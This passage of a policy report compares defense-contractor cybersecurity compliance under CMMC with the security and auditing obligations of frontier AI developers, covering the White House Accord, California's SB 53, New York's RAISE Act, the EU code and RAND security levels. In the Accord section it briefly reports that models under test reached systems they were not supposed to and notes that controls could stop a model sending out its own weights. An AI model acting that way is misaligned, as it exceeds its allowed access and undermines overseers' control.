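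Prompt patching may not have protected the company in the second case either. In early March 2021, intruders who already had access used four flaws in its email server to install more tools. Microsoft had released fixes for those flaws only at the start of that month. Investigators never learned how the first intruders got in, so nobody can say whether full compliance would have kept them out.

### What the stricter requirements add

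Ross and colleagues assumed that some attacks would succeed. Their supplement, NIST SP 800-172, has 35 requirements meant to make a network harder to enter, limit what an intruder can do inside it and keep it working during an attack. One calls for two people to approve the most sensitive operations, so a thief with one administrator's password could not carry them out alone. Another calls for regularly rebuilding selected systems from a clean copy, which removes an intruder's tools even if nobody has noticed them.

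Each of the 35 requirements applies only if a federal agency writes it into a contract. The Pentagon chose 24 of them for CMMC Level 3, and the eCFR lists those in full.

| Area | Number | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2 | Allow only devices it owns or issues; control transfers between security zones |
| Training | 2 | Train staff every year on advanced attackers and run practical exercises |
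| Configuration | 3 | Keep a trusted record of approved components and an automated inventory; automatically find and remove or quarantine bad ones |
| Identification | 2 | Make devices prove their identity cryptographically; block unknown ones |
| Incident response | 2 | Run a security operations center around the clock; have a response team ready within 24 hours |
| Personnel | 1 | Protect systems if worrying information emerges about someone with access |
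| Risk assessment | 7 | Use threat intelligence, hunt for hidden intruders, use automated analysis, justify security choices in writing, test whether they work, and manage supplier risks (two requirements) |
| Security assessment | 1 | Test its defenses with simulated attacks at least once a year |
| Communications | 1 | Isolate systems physically or logically |
| Integrity | 3 | Verify critical software; cover or separate factory equipment; use outside warnings to guide detection |

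Level 3 is a serious improvement on Level 2. Its isolation requirement directly addresses the flat network, and threat hunting addresses the intruder who stays for a year. But the Pentagon left out eleven of the requirements NIST recommended against such attackers, including the two-person rule, regular rebuilding of systems and decoys. These are among the measures that matter most once an attacker is inside.

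Each Level 3 requirement is worth one point, and a company must have a perfect Level 2 result before DIBCAC starts its assessment. A company that meets at least 20 of the 24 requirements can get conditional status, but seven requirements must be among those it meets. One of the seven is the written justification of security choices. Isolation, simulated attacks and software verification can be met later, which is hard to defend if the aim is to stop a state attacker.

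The Pentagon's planning figures put about 1,500 companies at Level 3, fewer than 1 percent of the defense industrial base. A company can also limit the strict requirements to an enclave. While the suspension lasts, the program cannot oblige any contractor to meet the requirements meant to counter state attackers.

The requirements are also aging. The CMMC rule still refers to the supplement's February 2021 text, although a new version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), came out in May.

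### Whether a compliant company is a secure one

"Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said in September 2026, as Harper reported. She complained that an assessment describes only one day. That is true, but the standard also requires companies to monitor their own controls continuously, and a company that does not loses 5 points. The Pentagon lacks a way to see that monitoring between assessments. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026) proposed automatically checking settings on the company's systems, such as whether multifactor authentication is switched on. This would catch some lapses within days, although it could not judge whether staff respond well to an alarm.

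Her complaint that CMMC ignores production lines is nearly right for Level 2. A milling machine that stores instructions for a turbine blade counts as a "specialized asset", a category for equipment that a company can't fully secure. The company must list the machine and explain how it manages the risk. The assessor reads the explanation but does not test the machine against the other requirements.

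At Level 3, assessors do test such equipment, and the company must either apply the stricter requirements to it or move it to a separate network. Davies's statement was therefore too broad for the program as written. But Level 3 was never going to apply to most factories, and neither level requires a plan for restarting a stopped production line.

The complaint about paperwork is harder to judge. Redspin, which sells CMMC services, said that a small subset of the requirements accounts for most of the reduction in risk, and named 18 of the 110. It cited client data but published no figures. It also asked the Pentagon to stop treating the 110 as a flat checklist. That criticism is only partly fair, because the scoring method already deducts up to 5 points, its heaviest penalty, for 11 of Redspin's 18. But five of the 18 are worth a single point, including protecting stored CUI and fixing the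 vulnerabilities that scans find.

Redspin has a better point about the final result, because full certification requires a company to meet all 110 requirements, regardless of how they are weighted. A company with every important control in place can still lose its status over a minor one, and it has to spend money on both kinds of control.

### Whether basic gaps explain most losses

Defenders of the standard can reply that contractors mostly lose data through the basic gaps it covers. The Russian campaign supports this, as do the audits that repeatedly found weak passwords and unpatched systems. If many suppliers lack multifactor authentication, an attacker has little reason to use a rare and expensive technique on them.

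The known cases probably overstate how often attackers use familiar methods, because investigators are more likely to notice an intruder who uses them. Attackers also adapt. CISA reported that the Russian groups looked for new ways in as contractors patched old flaws, and switched to other accounts after some victims reset the passwords on stolen ones. Closing the basic gaps makes each theft take more time and money, but a group that badly wants a particular file can spend more of both.

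The benefit also depends on how many holders of the same file meet the standard. Suppose six companies have a drawing, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of losing it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it is about 26 percent. If full compliance cuts a company's risk to 1 percent, and all six comply, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If only five comply, it is nearly 10 percent, and more if attackers focus on the sixth. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how one noncompliant subcontractor can weaken the protection gained from the others' compliance.

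### How to find out whether compliance prevents theft

The natural test is to compare break-ins at compliant and non-compliant companies. Neither Davies nor Redspin made this comparison, and the two CISA advisories don't give the victims' assessment scores. The Pentagon has much of the data needed, since it receives contractors' incident reports and its databases hold their scores and the detailed results of certified companies.

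Simply comparing incident reports with scores would mislead, however. Companies with good logs notice intruders that less careful companies miss, so compliant companies could report more break-ins while suffering fewer. Companies with the most valuable information also attract more attacks and have more reason to get certified.

A better study would remove both problems. The government could offer to pay for security help at similar small suppliers chosen by lottery, then send the same investigators to search for intruders at every company in the lottery. If the help cut the yearly break-in rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, a study with about 280 companies in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference after a year. If the help only halved the rate, the study would need about 900 in each group, and more if some recipients never finished the work. The grants that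 Congress has considered would cover about 490 outside assessments, enough to study the larger effect but not the smaller one.

Simulated attacks would give a faster answer. Hired testers could try to break into companies with high and low verified scores, without knowing which was which. If they succeeded at 80 percent of the low scorers and 50 percent of the high scorers, about 40 companies in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testers working under contract for a few weeks could measure how well the standard stops the ordinary methods that state groups have used against contractors, but they would learn little about whether it would stop an intelligence service that had years to work.

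## What AI developers now promise about security, and who checks

An AI company's most valuable files are usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, therefore attract some of the same state-backed thieves as defense contractors.

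California and the European Union already have binding rules on how AI developers protect their model weights, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws sets up routine government inspections like those DIBCAC carries out at defense contractors. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary pledges. In the newest one, six companies commit to hiring outside auditors to check how they monitor their models' behavior, but not how well they guard the weights.

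### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights. Sixteen companies signed a similar list at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks.

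Neither pledge defined how much security was enough, named anyone to check companies' security, or set a penalty for companies that broke it. But the Seoul pledge led more companies to put their security plans in writing, and California later required such documents.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Each promised four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

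| Layer | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and see that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
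| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and see that the company fixes any problems |

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

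The audits do not have to cover the security of model weights. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, but as something a model might threaten. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives a near-complete account of the text, reports no promise to protect weights from theft. The auditor's task is to assess the controls, monitoring and detection that the Accord describes. The White House said in a December statement that the auditor's job was "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

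The Accord clearly covers an auditor's test of whether a company would notice a model trying to break into another firm's server during training. But if the auditor also asks whether a thief with one engineer's password could copy the model's weights, the company could reply that this is outside the job it hired the auditor to do.

The two subjects overlap a little, because controls that stop a model from reaching outside systems may also stop it from sending out its own weights. Several of the companies had reported that models under test reached systems they were not supposed to, which probably explains why the Accord concentrates on this danger. A company could also ask its auditor to check more, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write new standards, which could cover theft.

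The Accord does not define who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. The Accord also does not say what independence requires, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. CMMC's conflict-of-interest rules bar an assessor from doing this for three years. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but readers can confirm the omission in the Accord itself.

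The Accord also creates no penalty for a company that misreports its compliance. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that Congress might turn the measures into law. General laws against deceiving customers and investors still apply to companies' public statements.

A June 2026 executive order took the same voluntary approach. It gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as continuing the 2023 commitments with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

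### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

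A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not define "unreleased", which presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download.

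The law sets no minimum level of security, whereas the 7012 clause holds every contractor with CUI to one standard. One company could promise that no employee can copy weights without a colleague's approval, while another promises only "industry-standard protections". Both would have a framework, but an investigator could much more easily show that the first had broken its promise.

Nobody outside the company has to verify the framework. The company must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against those risks. When it releases a model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that they were not involved at all. It may redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, provided it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full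 version for five years. Redaction leaves the public with little to compare against the company's practice, though there are good reasons not to publish a detailed security plan.

A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. All covered developers are under a similar ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly but carelessly overstated its security could therefore still break the law, whereas the False Claims Act requires the government to show at least reckless disregard of the truth.

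Companies also face penalties for failing to publish the required documents or to follow their own frameworks, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The state attorney general brings these cases, and a court sets the amount based on the severity of the violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a second Legislature analysis. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the large-developer rules can cover, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company with several violations could pay more than once.

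Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The report must include a short description of the event and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model (Mayer Brown, 2025). But a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report it. A defense contractor that discovered a comparable theft of CUI would have to report it within 72 hours.

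SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are employees and whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, so it would not cover an outside security consultant like the one MORSECORP hired.

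Employees are protected from retaliation, but they get no share of any penalty and cannot sue on the state's behalf as a whistleblower can under the False Claims Act. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly report on employees' disclosures.

The law's future is uncertain because a federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

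### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite parts of it. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It "closely tracks" California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

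New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers, defined by the same $500 million threshold as in California, must publish a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices. As in California, each company chooses its own measures, and the act prohibits materially false statements. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Davis Polk, compared with 15 days in California.

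Under New York's amended RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees would depend on New York's general labor law, which protects workers who report violations of law or dangers to the public.

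New York's act differs most from California's in who can supervise the companies. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The department already requires financial companies to certify their compliance with its rules every year, and it can examine them. It could in principle do something similar for AI developers.

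### The EU's law and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on. California's law only requires a company to describe its security and then do what it described. The EU act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

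"Adequate" is vague, so the European Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

Under the safety and security chapter, a company must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it aims to stop, including outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. It must then choose measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists examples for unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of every device that stores them, encrypting them, and limiting who can reach them. A company may use other measures that are equally effective. The chapter does not require every signatory to plan for a determined foreign intelligence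 service, although a company should do so if it expects one to attack.

Signatories describe their security to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within about five days, even if no one has been hurt. The code's reporting rule is much stricter than the one in California's law.

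The code calls for outside security reviews only where needed. The AI Office can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a company to fix problems. Since August 2, 2026, the act has also let the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

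### Defense contracts and Section 1513

Some frontier developers are already defense suppliers. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

A developer that handles CUI under the 7012 clause has the same duties and False Claims Act liability as any other contractor, but the weights of a model it built with its own money for the general market would not ordinarily be CUI. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal outside the ordinary purchasing rules, and the clause applies to such deals only if the parties include it.

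Congress addressed this gap in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, supply chain weaknesses, and theft of AI systems, and it should be strictest for the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

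Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to build on existing programs and to put the requirements into its purchasing rules. It names CMMC, now partly suspended, as one of those programs. The requirements would then apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Congress asked for a progress report by June 16, 2026. The section places duties on the Pentagon, so developers have no obligations under it until the department writes the requirements into contracts.

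### RAND's five levels and what developers say about themselves

The most widely used scale for comparing these promises comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organization RAND. It sorts attackers by their resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attack that the company could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
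|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

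RAND's security levels describe the results that security should achieve, while NIST SP 800-171 lists measures to take. The levels are therefore better for judging whether a theft would succeed, but they are harder to check. An assessor can look for an inactive account but cannot easily prove that a hundred skilled people would fail to break in. RAND recommends specific measures for each level but runs no certification program. In 2024, it judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

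Four developers' published positions from 2025 compare with the scale as follows.

| Developer | What it said | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It had put in place protections meant to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state groups | About SL3, except for some insiders |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security should reach SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it | SL2 to SL4, as targets |
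| OpenAI, April 2025 | Models with "High" capability need stronger security controls, with regular outside audits among the measures it listed | None given |
| xAI, August 2025 | Its security was enough to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information | About SL3 |

The matches for Anthropic and xAI are approximate, because neither company was reporting a RAND assessment. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly, but as targets, which do not show that it has reached them. None of the four companies said that it could stop a state's top-priority operation. The ratings in the right-hand column are based on the companies' own descriptions and are only as accurate as those descriptions.

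California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to follow the security practices in the frameworks they write under the law, and it forbids them to lie about doing so.

### The obligations compared

| Obligation | Whom it binds | What it promises about weights | Who verifies it | What follows a false statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) pledges | Companies that signed | Investment in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for unreleased weights | Nobody named | No penalty in the pledges | Historical, voluntary |
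| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI/SpaceX | Nothing specific | An outside auditor checks controls on models' behavior; a board committee reviews the findings | No penalty in the Accord | Voluntary; companies must hire auditors by December 31 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework duties only above $500 million in revenue | A published account of how the company secures unreleased weights, which it must follow | No required outside check; employees can report violations | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable | In force |
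| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers whose models fall under New York's law | A published account of cybersecurity practices | The Department of Financial Services can write and enforce rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk; the code binds only signatories | Adequate cybersecurity; signatories set a goal and choose measures to meet it | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to formal requests | Fining powers since August 2, 2026 |
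| Section 1513 | The Pentagon; later, its AI suppliers | A framework that must address the theft of AI systems | For the Pentagon to decide, building on programs such as CMMC | Possible False Claims Act liability once the requirements are in contracts | Law since December 2025; binds suppliers only through contracts |
| 7012 clause | Developers whose contracts include it | Protection of CUI, which ordinarily excludes commercial weights | Mostly the company; DIBCAC assesses a few | False Claims Act liability | In force |

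## What the contractor record predicts for AI developers

Contractors' statements about their own security were unreliable under five conditions. Buyers could not see a supplier's security, the military bore most of the loss from a theft, outsiders rarely checked, penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, and companies often misunderstood the standard. AI developers work under most of these conditions too. The clearest exception is that a developer loses something valuable of its own when a thief copies its model weights.

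### The five conditions

AI customers can't see a developer's security any better than the Navy could see its suppliers'. A business that rents access to a model can test its answers, but it can't find out how many of the developer's employees can copy the weights. Professional testers often can't either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that most evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, and that they mostly examine models, not the companies' own practices. AI customers also have less reason to ask about security than the Navy did, because the Navy owned the secrets its suppliers held, while a business that rents a chatbot loses little if a foreign state copies the model.

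Outside checks of weight security are also rarer than checks of contractors, because no US agency has a team like DIBCAC for AI developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and every major US developer takes part voluntarily, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But CAISI tests the models, so its assessments are little help in judging whether a thief could copy them.

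Relative to company size, American penalties are smaller for AI developers than for defense contractors. LOGZONE, the Navy contractor that posted a perfect score, paid a settlement equal to 74 percent of what the Navy had paid it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for an AI company that takes in $10 billion a year. European law is the main exception to these low penalties, since the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $300 million for the same company.

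Contractors had a common standard and still misread it, while each AI developer mostly writes its own. The commentary site The State of AI points out that in established security certifications, an outsider writes the rules, another outsider applies them, someone vouches for that assessor, and the buyer gets a document. The risk category that OpenAI assigned to its Astra model came with none of these. AI developers do have one advantage in that they know which files are their weights, whereas contractors often couldn't tell which files were CUI.

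The loss from a theft is harder to assign. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights can endanger both the developer's business and its country's technological lead. The developer's share of the loss determines how much security it would buy for its own sake. As an invented example, suppose that $150 million a year in extra security cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, and that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The security then saves the developer an expected $80 million a year, $70 million less than it costs, although the total benefit is nearly six times the cost. If a theft would instead cost the developer $4 billion, the security would save it $160 million a year, and it would buy the security unprompted.

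A rival that used stolen weights to undercut the developer's prices could cause a loss that large. But the developer might lose hardly any customers if a spy agency quietly used the model for hacking. Developers therefore have the weakest commercial reason to guard against spy agencies, the thieves that governments worry about most.

### The case that the record transfers

Contractors had more reasons to report accurately than AI developers have. They had a written standard, a contract that bound them to it, a score that an assessor could recalculate, and a fraud law that paid whistleblowers. Yet LOGZONE and MORSECORP both posted scores that were too high by about 250 points or more. If these measures didn't produce accurate statements, the weaker American rules for AI developers probably won't either.

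Contractors with money also failed to meet the requirements. In Sera-Brynn's assessments, large contractors met less than 60 percent of them on average, and Raytheon and Honeywell were among the companies that settled fraud cases.

Boeing is the best counterexample to the claim that AI developers are too few, too rich and too exposed to the consequences of failure to repeat the contractors' mistakes. It is one of very few makers of large airliners, it has a big budget, and a crash damages its business. Brundage and colleagues recount how the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gradually let the company approve more of its own work, until Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39 percent reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences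 for raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The Boeing case shows that owning the asset at risk doesn't ensure that a company will protect it when a deadline is close and the danger is uncertain. AI developers face the same trade-off, because requiring two people to approve every copy of the model weights slows researchers every day but helps only if someone tries to steal them. Boeing is a single case from an industry with an exceptional safety record, so it can't show how often self-certification fails at large companies.

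### The case that AI developers are different

The Pentagon needed about 26,667 assessments a year to certify 80,000 contractors, whereas the number of AI developers is closer to ten. On the assumptions behind the earlier capacity estimate, assessing one contractor takes one person about 1.25 months. Even if assessing an AI developer took a hundred times as long, assessing ten a year would require about 104 full-time assessors, less than a tenth of the number certified for CMMC in August 2026. Finding people with the right skills would be harder than that figure suggests, but their workload would be manageable.

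AI developers can also afford outside assessments. Even if an assessment cost a hundred times the Pentagon's estimated assessor's fee of $31,000, the $3.1 million would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that California's large-developer rules can cover. By comparison, certification could take 17 percent of a small machine shop's defense revenue.

Most contractors who fell short of the standard seem to have made honest mistakes, and many had never read it, whereas AI companies employ specialists who have. One commentator, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier developers at roughly RAND's SL3, a security level that can stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Most of the small suppliers that Sera-Brynn assessed would have been far below that level.

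Two further differences would reduce the number of known false statements by AI developers without making their statements any more accurate. Developers have no common standard, so they can't post a false score, but they can describe their security in terms too vague to test. The False Claims Act applies to a developer only where the government pays it, so most statements about weight security carry no risk of a suit under the Act.

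The Pentagon may partly close that second gap. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the law on securing the AI that the department buys, applies to companies with a "contract or other agreement". That wording appears to include the "other transaction" deals that the 7012 clause does not cover by default. The law also explicitly covers model weights.

On balance, AI developers are much less likely than contractors to lack basic protections, and a shortage of inspectors need not stop anyone from checking them. The contractor record is a better guide to whether developers will overstate their security. A developer that has actually reached SL3 has commercial and political reasons to sound closer to SL4, and few outsiders could tell the difference.

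### Two explanations of the CMMC suspension

The July 2026 suspension is the part of the record that matters most for plans to audit AI, and it has two reasonable explanations.

The scale explanation for the suspension is that the Pentagon tried to inspect too many small companies with too few assessors. Davies blamed the shortage of assessors, and experts had told Host two months earlier that the program needed thousands of them. If scale fully explains the suspension, we can infer almost nothing from it about AI, where the companies are few and rich.

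One explanation for the suspension is that governments delay any costly check once it slows something they want. The Department of War (2026) announced the suspension as part of a policy of "prioritizing speed to capability". Assessors also still had spare capacity that summer, so the predicted shortage of assessors had mostly not happened.

The breadth of the suspension favors the speed explanation. The department stopped requiring outside certification for everyone, including the government's own Level 3 assessments of about 1,500 companies, when it could have exempted small suppliers and kept certification for its largest contractors. The breadth may also have a more innocent explanation. A pause for everyone is simpler while officials rewrite the rules, and Level 3 companies first need a certificate from a private assessor. Restarting certification for large contractors alone would support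 the scale explanation, while leaving it suspended for them too would support the speed explanation.

The federal government has already shortened one review of AI models to avoid slowing development. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an order on reviewing new models, telling reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the US lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the version he signed in June gave it 30, according to PPC Land. California and New York had both cut the maximum fines in their AI laws before finalizing them. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development when it writes security requirements.

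Still, governments have kept some checks. California's law and the EU's power to fine both took effect on schedule, and the administration set dates for the Accord's auditors in December. Those auditors don't have to approve models before release, which may be why the companies and the White House could agree on them. The speed explanation predicts trouble mainly for checks that can delay a product. Outside audits of weight security wouldn't have to delay anything, so their advocates have a reason to keep them separate from release decisions.

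Supporters of auditing can also argue that checks speed up an industry's growth. Brundage and colleagues note that industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. That argument is strongest where customers fear the product, as early airline passengers did, but few AI customers currently choose a model based on how well its developer protects the weights.

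### Proposals to audit frontier developers

Congress has borrowed most directly from defense contracting, since Section 1513 builds on CMMC. The law firm Freshfields says in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that Congress is following a "familiar playbook" from the defense industrial base.

CMMC is an awkward base for AI security requirements. Section 1513 requires the strictest tier to protect AI systems about as well as the government protects its national security systems, but NIST did not design CMMC's 110 core requirements to stop advanced state attackers. The Pentagon also suspended the part of CMMC that used outside assessors less than seven months after Congress passed the law. It could still write strong requirements for AI, but under present policy developers might certify their own compliance.

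Brundage and colleagues went further in January 2026. They propose that private auditors, with deep access to confidential information, verify developers' claims and judge their practices against outside standards. Theft of weights is one of the risks they want audits to cover. They define four levels of assurance:

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, with a focus on particular systems | The best current practice; proposed as the starting point for all frontier AI |
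| AAL-2 | Less, with more confidential information and a view of the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less still, with more direct verification | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Hardly at all; the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

They draw lessons from food testing, consumer products, safety engineering, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. They leave out defense contracting, although it is a large, recent case of companies attesting to their own cybersecurity. That case supports some of their recommendations and complicates others.

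The contractor record supports starting with modest audits. The assessment that found a 280-point error in LOGZONE's score relied mainly on documents and questions. A check far short of AAL-4 can therefore catch a gross misstatement, provided the company has claimed something definite. Brundage and colleagues warn that verification achieves little if a company claims only that it "thought about safety", so they also want auditors to apply outside standards.

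It also supports their worry about auditors who depend on their clients. They cite Enron, which paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before it collapsed. They want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence than Enron, because researchers there changed how auditors were chosen and paid and measured the result.

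The defense record fits less well with their preference for private auditors over government ones. They argue that governments struggle to hire experts, keep up with the technology and match private salaries, and that a single authority over all AI auditing would have too much power. Those are good reasons for private audits of how models behave, but weaker ones for private audits of weight security. The Pentagon needed private assessors because it had tens of thousands of companies to visit, while only a handful of AI companies would need visits. Governments also know more about the likely thieves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A small government team supervising private specialists may be better suited to auditing weight security.

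CMMC exposed a weakness in the proposal to put audits into government purchasing. If an audit exists only because a buyer asks for it, the buyer can later drop it. The Pentagon removed its certification requirement with two memoranda, without changing any regulation.

OpenAI has also proposed federal rules that include yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued in June that the audits and other main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. The Accord has a similar sequencing problem, because companies must hire an auditor a month before their standards for the controls are due.

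Desai, whose firm sells audits, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and clear statements of what an audit left out. She describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. A score can mislead in the same way. Georgia Tech's 98 allegedly described a network that did not exist. An audit of an AI developer would need to cover contractors and cloud providers with access to its model weights.

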